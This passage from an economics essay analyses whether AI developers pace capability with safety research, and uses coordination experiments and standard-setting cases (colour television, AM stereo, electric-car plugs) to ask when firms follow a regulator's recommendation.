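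Whether the firms pace depends mainly on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, pacing forever isn't an equilibrium. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the firms face a coordination problem.

The middle range exists because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lower them at a rate of 1, and let safety advance at half of full speed. A firm that slows to that speed gives up profit growth of 1. If its rival slows down too, it gets half of that back, so the net cost is only 0.5. A risk between 0.5 and 1 is then large enough to make slowing down together worthwhile, but too small to make a firm slow down while its rival keeps racing. (The risk here is the "effective hazard", a constant risk that would make racing forever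 worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing risk.)

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which this risk is 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that start level with each other and with safety get 0.4 each if they pace forever and about 0.345 if they race, measured against their starting profits. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival is certain to keep racing, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races, although the difference is tiny.

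The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away, but this threat is less effective when they can develop new models in secret. If the risk is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, a firm that races while its rival paces gets a payoff of about 0.417 if the rival never finds out, slightly more than the 0.4 it would get from pacing. If the rival notices immediately, the payoff falls to 0.345. The firms can therefore sustain pacing in the middle range only if they discover each other's progress quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so the firms still have to expect each other to pace.

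These results depend on what the firms stand to lose. The model counts a disaster only as lost profits for the two firms, not as harm to anyone else. A risk too low to make them slow down could still be far too high for the public. An announcement wouldn't help in that case, because racing would be more profitable for each firm whatever it expected the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider harm into account. A penalty for getting ahead of safety is one way to make them do so, and a large enough one might move them into the range where each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

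The firms in the model also know exactly how far safety research has advanced. Real developers would have to measure its progress, and they might disagree about how, just as the people around the bay disagree about how to limit fishing. A regulator could give them a common definition of pacing by publishing a threshold, even if it could not fine anyone for crossing it.

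## Laboratory tests of whether people follow a recommendation that favours others

In a laboratory, researchers can remove the fine, the legal advantage and the expert report, and test whether a recommendation alone changes what people do. The hard case is a recommendation that suits one player better than the other, which is what Birch faces when the regulator picks protocol A. Schelling thought that even the drivers held back by a bystander directing traffic would obey him, but this was a thought experiment.

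### A spinner, a stranger and a quiz winner

McAdams and Nadler paid 95 students to play a Hawk/Dove game, in which each of two players can insist or yield. A player who insisted while the other yielded won $2, and the other got nothing. If both yielded, they got $1 each, and if both insisted, they lost $1 each. The game has two stable outcomes, each with one player insisting and the other yielding.

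Each student played about nine rounds, each against a new, anonymous partner. Some groups received no message. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round, and it landed on one of the two stable outcomes. The remaining groups had leaders who wrote the recommended moves on a blackboard. Some leaders were chosen by lottery and others for scoring highest in a quiz on a recent state election. The researchers secretly gave the leaders the sequence the spinner had produced, and paid them more if more pairs followed it. The experimenter told all the players they were free to ignore the message.

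| Source of the message | Players who made the recommended move |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

Without a message, 51% of players made the move that one would have recommended. Each kind of message raised that share significantly. Players followed quiz winners significantly more often than the spinner. They followed lottery leaders about as often as quiz winners, but the difference between lottery leaders and the spinner could have been due to chance. The spinner obviously had no knowledge or authority, yet it accounted for 14 of the 25 points in the largest effect.

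This was a demanding test for the player told to yield. If both players followed the message, that player got nothing, whereas two players who each chose at random could expect 50 cents. But yielding made sense for anyone who thought the other player was more than 50% likely to insist. Players followed a message to yield more readily than a message to insist, perhaps because insisting could cost them a dollar, though the message seems to have raised compliance by about the same amount in both cases.

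The effect is smaller for pairs of players than for individuals. A pair reaches a stable outcome if both players follow the message or both do the opposite. If their choices were independent, about 55% of pairs would reach a stable outcome at 65% compliance, compared with 50% without a message. With the quiz winners, the figure would be about 64%. A regulator that wants comparable test results should care more about the figures for pairs.

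McAdams and Nadler also asked the students to rate how fair their opponents' moves had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. Moves that matched the message averaged 5.3 and other moves 4.5. Students were especially critical of opponents who insisted when the message had favoured yielding. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people in coordination problems feel obliged to do what others expect of them, even when the expectation comes from a spinner. If so, a regulator could acquire some legitimacy just by helping firms coordinate. But Green could reply that the students were only annoyed with opponents who had risked a costly clash.

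### Adding a legal rule

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), by the same two researchers, tested legal rules instead of a spinner, using imaginary disputes. In the first, 361 people recruited online imagined that they had adopted a kitten, that someone had stolen it, and that a stranger called Morgan had bought it in good faith. Each side had to decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to insist on keeping the cat or give in. Some participants learned that an old court case made Morgan the owner, while the rest learned that no court had decided the question. In both versions a lawsuit would cost too much and the police wouldn't get involved, so neither side had a penalty to fear.

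McAdams and Nadler also had to rule out respect for the law, so they compared two versions that differed in one outcome. In the Hawk/Dove version, if both sides insisted, the cat would disappear and might be destroyed, which counted as a loss of $200 to each. In the other version, it would go to a responsible owner far away, which counted as a gain of $50 to each. Everything else stayed the same. Insisting alone was worth $400, giving in alone was worth nothing, and each side got $100 if both gave in.

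That change turns the dispute into a prisoner's dilemma, where expecting Morgan to insist gives the participant no reason to give in, though respect for the law still might. The researchers therefore attributed any fall in insisting in this game to legitimacy. They subtracted it from the fall in the Hawk/Dove game and attributed the rest to coordination.

In the second dispute, 92 law students imagined negotiating a contract with a man called George. They had settled everything except what a party who broke the contract would have to pay. The student preferred one remedy and George another, and if they wrote down different remedies there would be no contract. For some students, the law supplied George's preferred remedy as a default, which the parties could freely replace. In the battle of the sexes version, each side would rather accept the other's remedy than lose the contract. In the comparison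 version, each would rather lose the contract. (McAdams and Nadler call this a prisoner's dilemma too. Strictly it isn't one, because the sides would still have no contract if both gave in, but it works as a comparison because insisting is always better.)

| Dispute and game | Insisted, no legal rule | Insisted, law favoured the other side | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, Hawk/Dove | 44% | 27% | 17 |
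| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| Contract, battle of the sexes | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% | 12 |

Subtracting gives a coordination effect of 15 points in the cat dispute and 18 in the contract dispute. Both estimates are uncertain. In the cat dispute, the 17-point fall was statistically significant on its own, but the difference in the law's effect between the two games was not (interaction p = 0.12). If the law had the same effect in both games, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in eight. McAdams and Nadler attribute the result to low statistical power.

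They report a significant interaction in the contract dispute, but this is hard to reconcile with the percentages. With roughly 23 students in each of the four groups, the 18-point estimate has a standard error of about 18 points, so chance could easily have produced it. When the two disputes are combined, with more weight given to the larger one, the estimated effect is about 16 points with a standard error of 9. This is some evidence for the focal point theory, but it is far from conclusive.

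The subtraction is also valid only if respect for the law affects people equally in both games. But if Morgan is equally likely to insist or give in, giving in costs a participant an average of $175 in the prisoner's dilemma and only $50 in the Hawk/Dove game. Someone with a mild respect for the law might give up $50 to obey it but not $175. Part of the effect that McAdams and Nadler attribute to coordination could therefore come from legitimacy.

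Another flaw would have made the coordination effect look too small. In a pilot study that described the outcomes without dollar values, 21.8% of those who read the prisoner's dilemma version said they would rather give in if Morgan insisted, and insist if Morgan gave in. They didn't see the game as a prisoner's dilemma, so the law could have worked on them as a focal point in both games. The main experiment added dollar values, which probably reduced this confusion.

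In the cat dispute, 97 participants said they had chosen what was deserved. The law made little difference to their decisions, and the danger to the cat didn't deter them from insisting. If Birch's managers are convinced that B deserves to win because Birch developed it first, a recommendation may have just as little effect on them. But the disputes were imaginary, and participants didn't win or lose money by their choices.

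### When nobody makes a recommendation

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested a subtler signal, a famous name. According to the instructions in their web appendix, people imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student in a game about Chicago skyscrapers. When both players would earn the same amount wherever they met, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two of them paired at random would meet 82% of the time.

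The researchers then made the payoffs slightly unequal. A meeting paid one player $100 and the other $101, and the building where they met determined who got the extra dollar. Only 60% of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two people would meet 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they tossed coins.

People may have risked $100 over a dollar because they were trying to accommodate each other. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* suggests an explanation based on "level-k" reasoning, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest players lean towards whatever pays them most. Someone who thinks one step further expects the other player to do that and, since the payoffs differ by only a dollar, goes to the other player's preferred building. If both players think one step further, each goes to the building the other prefers, and they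 miss each other. If the difference in payoffs is large enough, one-step thinkers go to their own preferred buildings and still miss each other.

Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, tested whether a more obvious signal would help players coordinate. Pairs of players saw a picture of a pie with one red slice and the rest white, and earned money if they chose the same slice. With two slices, the results broadly matched the earlier finding that conflict weakens focal points. With eleven slices, the red one stood out much more, and people chose it about 20% more often, both when the players' interests agreed and in games like the battle of the sexes. Conflict still reduced the red slice's appeal.

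Making the red slice more obvious had no effect in most of the games where slices also differed in how much money there was to divide or how fairly they divided it. In one of these games, matching on red paid 12 and 9, but another slice paid 10 and 11, so players could choose by payoff instead of colour. A regulator that heavily publicizes one protocol may likewise fail to sway firms if another would treat them more equally.

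In a second experiment, 98 people saw all four sizes of pie. They chose red more often in almost every game, and nearly as often with two slices as with eleven. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think people learned to use the colour when it was obvious and then kept using it when it was less obvious. This fits McAdams's suggestion, in the airport lounge example, that a rule that works in an easy case can be extended to harder ones.

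Raising the stakes doesn't seem to improve coordination when payoffs are unequal. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that, whatever the amount at stake, the coordination rate stayed close to the rate predicted for players who choose at random in equilibrium. Emphasizing the shared benefit may help a little more. Rojo Arjona and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Penczynski and others, who split each payoff into parts to draw attention to what both players gained by matching. Coordination improved when the common part was very prominent, but conflicting interests still reduced it.

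### When the other player gets much more

Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, gave participants explicit recommendations and varied how unfavourable these were to the losing player. Crawford and colleagues, by contrast, had not told their participants to go to the Sears Tower. The 2018 study's 288 participants in Istanbul, mostly undergraduates, played games in which two players earned money only if one took the better role and the other took the worse one. A computer randomly chose who should take each role and told both players. If players cared only about money, following the computer's recommendation was a correlated equilibrium.

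Each participant played one of six games, for nine rounds with recommendations and nine without. In a further nine rounds, one player decided whether to ask for recommendations. The table shows how often players yielded, meaning they chose the worse role. The second column shows how sure a player must be that the other will take the better role before yielding is worthwhile. This threshold is *M*/(*M* + *n*), where *M* is the better payoff and *n* the worse, the same formula that gave Birch's threshold of 62.5%.

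| Payoffs of the better and worse roles | Confidence needed to yield | Yielded with no recommendation | Yielded when recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 59% | 41% | 84% |
| 13 and 7 | 65% | 38% | 79% |
| 10 and 4 | 71% | 32% | 67% |
| 7 and 1 | 88% | 24% | 58% |
| 10 and 1 | 91% | 20% | 47% |
| 13 and 1 | 93% | 18% | 41% |

Players who had the better role followed the computer's recommendation between 87% and 94% of the time. The others followed it less often when the gap between the payoffs grew, and also when the worse payoff shrank, which left them with less to lose by disobeying. Even in the most unequal game, more than twice as many of these players yielded with a recommendation as without one.

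Anbarcı and colleagues explain the pattern by a dislike of falling behind. Suppose a player loses α units of satisfaction for each unit by which the other gets ahead. Following a recommendation that pays the player *n* and the other *M* is then worth *n* − α(*M* − *n*), while a mismatch is worth nothing, so the player should follow it only if α is no more than *n*/(*M* − *n*). That limit is 2.33 when the roles pay 10 and 7, and 0.08 when they pay 13 and 1. For Birch, with payoffs of 5 and 3, it is 1.5. On this explanation, some participants preferred both players to get nothing because they thought the gap was too large.

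But doubt that the other player will follow the recommendation would produce the same order. As the table shows, compliance falls steadily as the confidence needed to yield rises. Both explanations depend only on the ratio of the worse payoff to the better one, so they rank the six games identically. In two of the games, doubt was justified. When the roles paid 10 and 1, the favoured players took the better role only 87% of the time, so the expected payoff was 1.3 for disobeying and 0.87 for yielding. Disobeying also paid slightly better when the roles paid 13 and 1. Players who disobeyed may have resented the unequal payoffs or gambled on getting the larger one.

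In an experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007), which Anbarcı and colleagues summarize, people followed recommendations more often when they played against computers that always obeyed than against other people. This suggests that doubt about whether the other player will obey does matter. But a computer doesn't enjoy its winnings, so playing against one may remove resentment as well as doubt. Researchers would need a human opponent who is certain to obey to separate the two.

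Players in Istanbul also learned from experience. They were up to about 30 percentage points more likely to follow an unfavourable recommendation if following the previous round's recommendation had worked, or would have worked had they done so. When one player in each pair could choose whether to have recommendations, the players asked for them 78% of the time, with no clear difference between the games. Players given the worse role then followed recommendations more often than before, but still only about half the time when that role paid 1 and the better role paid 10 or 13. This part of the experiment always came last, so practice could explain the increase. Players who had asked for a recommendation were no more likely to follow it than their partners were.

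Other experiments that Anbarcı and colleagues describe suggest that people don't follow a recommendation just because it has been made. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that recommendations worked better if following them was an equilibrium in which both players could expect to earn more than by choosing at random. Bone and colleagues (2013) found that recommendations worked less well when the players could have earned more in total through a cooperative outcome that nobody had recommended. Both results fit the idea that a regulator's choice has to be good enough, as well as public, for firms to follow it.

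### Why the results look so different

A signal can work much less well when players' interests conflict and still be better than no signal. The findings of Crawford and colleagues and of McAdams and Nadler are compatible because the two experiments make different comparisons. Crawford and colleagues compared a game with conflict to one without it, and found that conflict reduced the share of players choosing the famous building from 90% to 60%. McAdams and Nadler used a game that always involved conflict, and compliance rose from 51% without a message to between 65% and 76% with one.

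A label is also more ambiguous than a recommendation. Someone who sees that the Sears Tower is famous must guess whether the other player will choose it for that reason, and when the payoffs differ, that player might decide by the money instead. In Istanbul, the computer told both players which role each should take, and both knew that it had. Each still had to trust the other to comply, but didn't have to guess whether the other had noticed the same clue. A regulator makes a recommendation when it announces "report under A", but supplies something more like a label when it publishes a ranking of protocols.

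Conflict is also different from inequality. If two firms would earn 5 and 3 from sharing one protocol, and 4 and 2 from sharing another, the results are unequal but both firms want the first protocol. Alder and Birch are in conflict because each does better under a different protocol. The skyscraper game had almost no inequality, since the players' payoffs differed by only a dollar, but the conflict was enough to make a label unreliable. The Istanbul games all had a conflict, and the recommendation had much less influence when the payoffs were 13 and 1 than when they were 10 and 7. So even a small conflict can keep firms from coordinating on an unspoken focal point, and a large payoff gap can lead the firm that would earn less to ignore an explicit recommendation.

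Birch's position is closer to the milder Istanbul games, since its threshold of 62.5% falls between those of the two games with the most compliance. If firms behaved like the participants in those games, Birch would use A about four times in five when the regulator recommended it.

### From students to firms

Some differences between firms and students raise that estimate, and others lower it. Players in the experiments couldn't talk to each other, whereas Alder and Birch can telephone each other. Talking could remove the uncertainty that made people disobey, though McAdams doubted that it always would. If Alder visibly committed itself to A, it would be nearly as predictable as Cason and Sharma's computer players, which always followed the recommendation. Aldama and colleagues cite experiments in which leaders who moved first became focal points for the other players. In the main experiments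 on recommendations, everyone chose at once, so the results don't measure how much a visible first move adds.

Meeting the same rivals repeatedly makes holding out more attractive. McAdams and Nadler never paired the same two players twice, so no one could gain by becoming known for insisting. Birch might refuse A this year so that Alder and the regulator take more account of its wishes next year. Its refusal also matters more in an industry of four firms than it would in a large group of students. But firms that have gained from following one recommendation may follow the next more readily, as the Istanbul players did.

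The spinner and the Istanbul computer favoured each player about equally often, whereas a regulator may favour Alder every time. This difference may matter less than it seems. Anbarcı and colleagues report that Kurz and others (2017) varied each player's chance of being favoured and found little effect on whether people followed recommendations. But players in a laboratory risk only small sums, while a firm that is never favoured may fall permanently behind.

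Firms may care about inequality without feeling envy. If matching on A gives Alder far more than Birch, Alder can spend the extra money on taking Birch's customers. Each unit of Alder's lead then costs Birch later business, and the formula for resentment also applies to this loss. Birch should refuse A if the loss is more than 1.5 per unit of the lead. This could make firms more sensitive to unequal standards than students are, at least when they compete directly.

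The experiments also included no established practice. McAdams and Nadler deliberately avoided competing focal points and gave the law as little legitimacy as they could. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a regulator introduces a new kind of test than when it replaces one that firms already use.

For safety standards, the most relevant experiment may be one by Tyran and Feld (2002), which McAdams and Nadler describe. Groups of three decided whether to contribute to something that benefited them all, though each person always earned more by withholding. When the experimenters imposed a penalty too small to change this, it had no noticeable effect. When the group had voted for the same penalty, contributions were three times as high. McAdams and Nadler think some people were willing to contribute if others did, and took the vote as a sign that others would. Their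 explanation assumes that these people preferred to cooperate even though it earned them less. If the managers of AI developers have such a preference, a public vote on a safety rule might lead them to follow it when an announcement from the regulator wouldn't.

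## How poor a chosen standard can be before firms leave it

Suppose every developer adopts protocol A because the regulator chose it, and researchers then publish a better test. A developer that switches will learn more about its own systems, but customers won't be able to compare its results with anyone else's. How much better the new test has to be before a developer switches depends largely on how many other developers it expects to stay with A.

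Let *n* be the value to a firm of being compatible with every other firm, *s* the share of the other firms on the official standard, and *k* the cost of switching. Assume that compatibility is worth more in proportion to the number of firms that share a standard, and that every firm not on the official standard uses the same rival. Staying is then worth *ns*. Leaving is worth *n*(1 − *s*), plus the rival's advantage in quality, minus *k*. The firm stays as long as the rival's advantage is at most

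*n*(2*s* − 1) + *k*.

With *n* = 10 and *k* = 1, a firm on the official standard stays with it if the rival's advantage is no more than 9 when 90% of the others use the official standard, but no more than 1 when half of them do. A firm that already uses the rival would incur the switching cost by joining the official standard, so it joins only if the rival's advantage is less than *n*(2*s* − 1) − *k*.

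| Share of others on the official standard | Largest gap at which a firm on it stays | Gap below which a firm on the rival joins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 10% | −7 | −9 |
| 0% | −9 | −11 |

A negative number means that the official standard must be better than the rival by that amount. When no other firm uses the official standard, a firm using the rival will switch only if the official standard is better by more than 11. An expected fine for using the rival, or a subsidy for using the official standard, raises every number in the last two columns by its amount.

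The nearest condition in the economics literature comes from Farrell and Klemperer. When a group of new users chooses between an established product and an incompatible newcomer, the newcomer's advantage has to outweigh the extra benefit of being compatible with the old product's existing users.

Since firms usually keep a standard for years, *s* should be the share of other firms they expect to stay. The rule then extends Alder and Birch's confidence thresholds to whole industries. A change in expectations can therefore bring a standard down suddenly. If the rival is better by 5, firms stay as long as they expect at least 70% of the others to stay, and they all leave once they expect fewer to.

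The rule predicts whether firms will stay with the standard but does not cover whether they have a duty to. Because its numbers are invented, it is better for comparing situations than for forecasting when a particular firm will leave.

### Lock-in and excess inertia

Lock-in means that firms stay with a standard they wouldn't choose if they were starting again, because leaving would cost them more than they would gain. If every firm is on the official standard, each will tolerate a gap of up to 11. If they all moved together, they would stay compatible with one another and pay only the switching cost of 1. So when the gap is between 1 and 11, they would all gain from moving together, but no firm would gain from moving alone. When an industry stays put although switching would be better overall, economists call it excess inertia.

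*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) finds that the benefits of standardization can't trap an industry in an inferior standard if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. Suppose Alder and Birch both want the new test, each knows that the other does, and they choose in turn. Alder can switch first because it knows that Birch will then want to follow.

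The trap becomes possible when firms are unsure of each other's preferences. Alder may want the new test but worry that Birch is content with A and won't follow. Farrell and Klemperer point out that talking doesn't necessarily help. They also doubt that the reassuring result holds in a large industry. The result requires each firm to see every earlier choice and trust a long chain of reasoning about what all the later firms will do, and people are bad at following such chains.

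Firms may each wait for another to switch first, even when they know they all want to switch. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied industries that can only switch gradually, where early adopters bear more than their share of the cost of temporary incompatibility. In an industry of eleven firms where the new test is better by 4, the first firm to leave gives up compatibility worth 10 and pays 1 to switch, so it is worse off by 7 until others join it. Each of the ten firms it leaves behind loses only 1. Farrell and Saloner compared these firms to penguins at the edge of the ice, which all want to fish but don't want to be first into the water in case of predators.

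The same paper also describes the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which an industry switches too readily because the firms that move ignore the harm to those that can't. Suppose half the firms are committed to A and the other half are new and choose together. The new firms get 10 each if they join A, or 5 plus the quality advantage if they share the new test among themselves, so they choose the new test if its advantage is more than 5. Each older firm then loses 5, so the industry as a whole gains only if the advantage is more than 10. A regulator that holds firms to an old standard may therefore be preventing a harmful split as well as protecting a bad choice.

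The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became dominant through small accidents and survived although other layouts, notably Dvorak's, were better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that nobody had shown it to be much worse. Farrell and Klemperer use the choices of new typists to estimate the minimum strength of the network effect. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY makes them 5% less productive at it, learning QWERTY costs them 1% of their earnings. New typists have nothing to unlearn, so *k* is zero, and nearly everyone else uses QWERTY, so *s* is close to 1. Since new typists still choose QWERTY, the tolerance rule implies that compatibility is worth at least 1% of their earnings.

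That calculation assumes the 5% is correct. If QWERTY is no worse than Dvorak, new typists would learn it even if compatibility were worth nothing. A standard's survival shows only that the gap in quality is smaller than firms will tolerate, so one has to know the size of the gap before concluding that coordination keeps them using the standard.

Several things can weaken lock-in. A large firm takes more of the industry with it when it moves, and fast growth makes existing users matter less to newcomers. Adapters also reduce the gap firms will tolerate. If an adapter preserves half the value of compatibility between two standards, a firm that would have tolerated a gap of 9 tolerates only 5. Farrell and Klemperer cite a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, that an incompatible improvement has to be "ten times better" to succeed. Testing any of this outside a laboratory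 requires studying industries in which a regulator chose a standard, or refused to, and firms were free to depart from that decision.

### Colour television: an official standard that hardly anyone used

In 1950 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, chose a colour television system that the industry never took up. *The Following Program* (Dishman 2013) recounts the case from the court files. The FCC thought it had to choose one system because there weren't enough frequencies for more. It compared three systems. The broadcaster CBS used a spinning disc of coloured segments in front of the picture tube. RCA, which made television sets and owned the rival network NBC, had an electronic system, and a smaller company called Color Television Inc. had another. The FCC thought CBS had the best picture and simple equipment, while RCA's colours were poor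 and its receivers bulky. It adopted the order choosing CBS on October 10, to take effect on November 20, according to the opinion of Judge Major, who heard the challenge to it.

CBS wanted its own system, but RCA sued to block the order, and several other set makers joined the case on RCA's side. RCA's chairman, David Sarnoff, who was not a neutral judge, called the CBS picture degraded.

The main difficulty was that Americans already owned between 7 and 9 million black-and-white sets, which couldn't show a CBS colour broadcast even in black and white without an adapter. Time's *Radio* put the price of the adapter at about $25, with another $50 for a converter to see the programme in colour. At those prices, equipping 7 million sets for colour would have cost $525 million, and the judges who first heard the case cited an estimate of more than $1 billion. A station that switched a programme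 to CBS colour would lose nearly all its viewers until they bought the equipment, and viewers had no reason to buy it until there were colour programmes to watch.

The FCC seems to have understood that it needed the manufacturers' cooperation. Heinl News Service (1950), a trade newsletter, reported that the FCC asked any firm prepared to start making sets for both kinds of broadcast within 30 days to say so by September 29. Two days before that deadline, the manufacturer Pilot Radio wrote to oppose the plan, arguing that better technology might soon make the CBS system obsolete. Even the president of Air King, who had strongly supported CBS during the hearings, told *Time* that switching to colour sets would be suicidal while materials were so short.

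The order had some legal force. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Radio Corp. of America v. United States* (1951) describes it as in effect permitting the CBS method and excluding the others, so a station couldn't lawfully broadcast in RCA's colour instead. But stations could carry on in black and white, and Pilot Radio argued that the FCC had no power over the manufacture of sets. CBS colour was therefore competing with black and white, which everyone already used. In the tolerance rule, *s* was close to zero, and a firm would have joined alone only if colour were worth far more to it than its existing audience.

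A court suspended the order until the Supreme Court upheld it in May 1951. CBS then broadcast in colour from June 25 to October 19, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Color Television*. In October 1951 the government banned the manufacture of colour sets to save materials for the Korean War. CBS gave up its system in March 1953, according to the Early Television Museum.

Meanwhile, an industry committee, the National Television System Committee (NTSC), had been working on a modified version of RCA's system, whose colour broadcasts existing sets could show in black and white. The FCC adopted it on December 17, 1953. In its order, reprinted as *FCC Report and Order* in Broadcasting Telecasting (1953), the FCC cited compatibility as one reason and noted that thirteen manufacturers had demonstrated receivers. The order also shows that CBS still thought the new system failed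 two of the criteria the FCC had used in 1950, but argued for applying them less strictly. A few companies, including Paramount's television business, opposed the system. Colour television developed more quickly after that, and the NTSC standard lasted for decades.

Firms may have rejected CBS colour for reasons other than expecting one another to reject it. The court case and the production ban left the system little time to succeed, and many manufacturers sincerely thought it was inferior. But the ban came a year after their refusals in September 1950, so it can't explain those. The FCC had the same power over stations in 1950 and 1953, so a lack of legal power can't explain why the 1950 standard failed and the 1953 standard succeeded. By 1953 the technology had improved, the war had ended, and stations could broadcast in colour without losing their black-and-white audience. Any of these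 changes could explain the difference.

The success of the second standard, NTSC, is not good evidence of lock-in either. Farrell and Shapiro (1992) judged PAL and SECAM, the later systems that much of the world adopted, to be significantly better. American stations kept using NTSC, but they needed the FCC's permission to use anything else, so one can't tell how long they would have tolerated a worse system if they had been free to leave it.

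### AM stereo: agreement without a regulator's choice

The FCC handled stereo sound on AM radio very differently. Braun (1994) recounts in *AM Stereo and the FCC* that the agency opened an inquiry in 1977 and chose a system from the electronics company Magnavox, but later reversed itself. On March 4, 1982, it voted to leave the choice to the market. Stations could pick any of five competing systems, including ones from Motorola, Harris and Kahn, and no official body told them which one other stations would use.

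James Quello, an FCC commissioner, went along with the decision but thought it "sheer folly" to expect the public to settle on a system in a reasonable time. Audio (1982), a hi-fi magazine, quoted his reasoning that the broadcaster has to choose first and guess which system listeners will accept. He also thought marketing would influence the result more than technical merit.

When five systems each have a fifth of the stations, a station loses no compatibility by moving from one to another. With *k* = 1, a quality advantage of just over 1 is enough to make it switch, so small differences between the systems, or a good sales campaign, can have large effects. Stations can also wait, and the economists Stanley Besen and Leland Johnson thought they did. According to Farrell and Klemperer, Besen and Johnson argued that AM stereo stalled because the systems were so similar and demand was so limited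 that nobody could start a bandwagon, and because stations feared that openly agreeing on one system would break competition law. *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry* (Besen and Johnson, 1986) concludes that formal standard setting may be especially important when users don't know one another's preferences and no technology is clearly preferred.

By January 1988 only two systems were still competing, and 70% of the stations broadcasting in stereo used Motorola's C-Quam, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The FCC again declined to choose. Its chairman said the losing company would probably go to court and delay the technology further. Quello now thought the market might make the decision he had wanted the FCC to make.

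Congress eventually required the FCC to adopt a single standard. By the time the FCC proposed C-Quam, 591 stations were using that system, 37 were using Harris's and fewer than 20 were using Kahn's, according to the FCC's own history. C-Quam therefore had at least 91% of the stereo stations. Manufacturers had sold 24 million C-Quam receivers, and 26 manufacturers offered at least one model. The FCC released its order on November 23, 1993, and affirmed it the following April in its *Supplemental Order* (1994) after finding that it had overlooked some comments.

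The official choice can't have caused most of this agreement, because the agreement came first. Penalties can't have either, because stations were free to use any of the systems until 1993. So this case separates coordination from enforcement, and it shows that firms can reach a common standard without a regulator, at least if they have a decade to do it. Motorola had publicly promised to do all it could to bring about an orderly outcome, so it probably provided some of the leadership that the FCC had declined to give. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists following a leader as one of the ways an industry can settle on a standard.

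Coordination is harder to separate from quality and marketing. Stations may have chosen C-Quam because receivers for it were common, because it worked better, or because Motorola sold it well. Quality would be the likelier explanation if stations that compared the systems side by side chose C-Quam as often in 1983, when few others had it, as in 1990.

The case also can't show what would have happened if the FCC had named a system in 1982. Quello assumed that an early choice would have sped things up, and Besen and Johnson's account supports him. But FM stations had about 70% of the American radio audience by 1985, so AM stereo might have struggled even with an official standard. Besen and Johnson also warned regulators against imposing a standard while technology is changing rapidly, a mistake the FCC had made with colour television.

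### Electric-car connectors: a subsidy against a rival's network

A subsidy gave the American government a milder way to support a standard for charging electric cars. In 2023 most carmakers selling in the United States used a plug called the Combined Charging System (CCS), which was backed by CharIN, an international association with nearly 300 members. Tesla used its own plug and had built the country's largest network of fast chargers around it.

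The Federal Highway Administration's *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Standards and Requirements* (2023) appeared on February 28 and took effect on March 30. It applied to federally funded chargers. Each station needed at least four charging ports, and every fast-charging port had to work with the American version of CCS, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOT Releases Final Standards for Federally Funded EV Charging Stations*. Electrek, a news site, put the subsidies for charging at $7.5 billion, including $5 billion for a national network of fast chargers along major roads. Companies that built chargers without this money could ignore the rule, and it didn't specify which socket carmakers had to put on their cars.

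Within months, Ford and General Motors announced that they would switch to Tesla's plug, and most of the other carmakers followed. The engineering body SAE published a standard for the plug, called J3400. The Federal Highway Administration said it would ask for comments on how to adjust its own standard to accommodate the plug the firms had chosen.

The tolerance rule gives a plausible explanation. Compatibility is worth roughly as much to a carmaker as the chargers its customers can use, and Tesla's network already had many. The federal money would fund more CCS chargers later but gave carmakers nothing for staying with CCS in the meantime. Once Ford and General Motors had moved, every other carmaker had to expect a smaller share of cars to use CCS, and so had less reason to stay with it.

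Still, the carmakers may have liked the plug itself, which is smaller and lighter. A carmaker that wanted only to give its customers access to Tesla's chargers could have supplied an adapter and kept its old socket. Changing the socket as well suggests that it expected Tesla's plug to become the standard or thought it was better. Interviews or internal documents could show which, but public announcements are less useful because they tend to list every advantage.

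The European Union went further than offering a subsidy. A 2014 directive required new public fast chargers to have at least the European version of CCS, whoever paid for them, and Tesla later built its European cars to use it. But the EU acted when there were far fewer electric cars and chargers, so it had a much smaller installed base to overcome, and the comparison doesn't show that a binding rule works and a subsidy doesn't. Under the rule, charging companies risked penalties if they disobeyed, and carmakers knew which plug they could count on finding across Europe. Since the rule applied to chargers, Tesla might have changed its cars for the second reason alone.

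The American half of the comparison is more informative, because carmakers there faced no penalty for leaving CCS and left it just after the government had backed it with money. This is good evidence that an official choice doesn't always determine what firms expect of one another, especially when a rival standard has a large installed base. It doesn't show how much effect the subsidy had, because nobody knows how many charging companies would have installed CCS ports without it.

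### Encryption: following a standard that most firms could ignore

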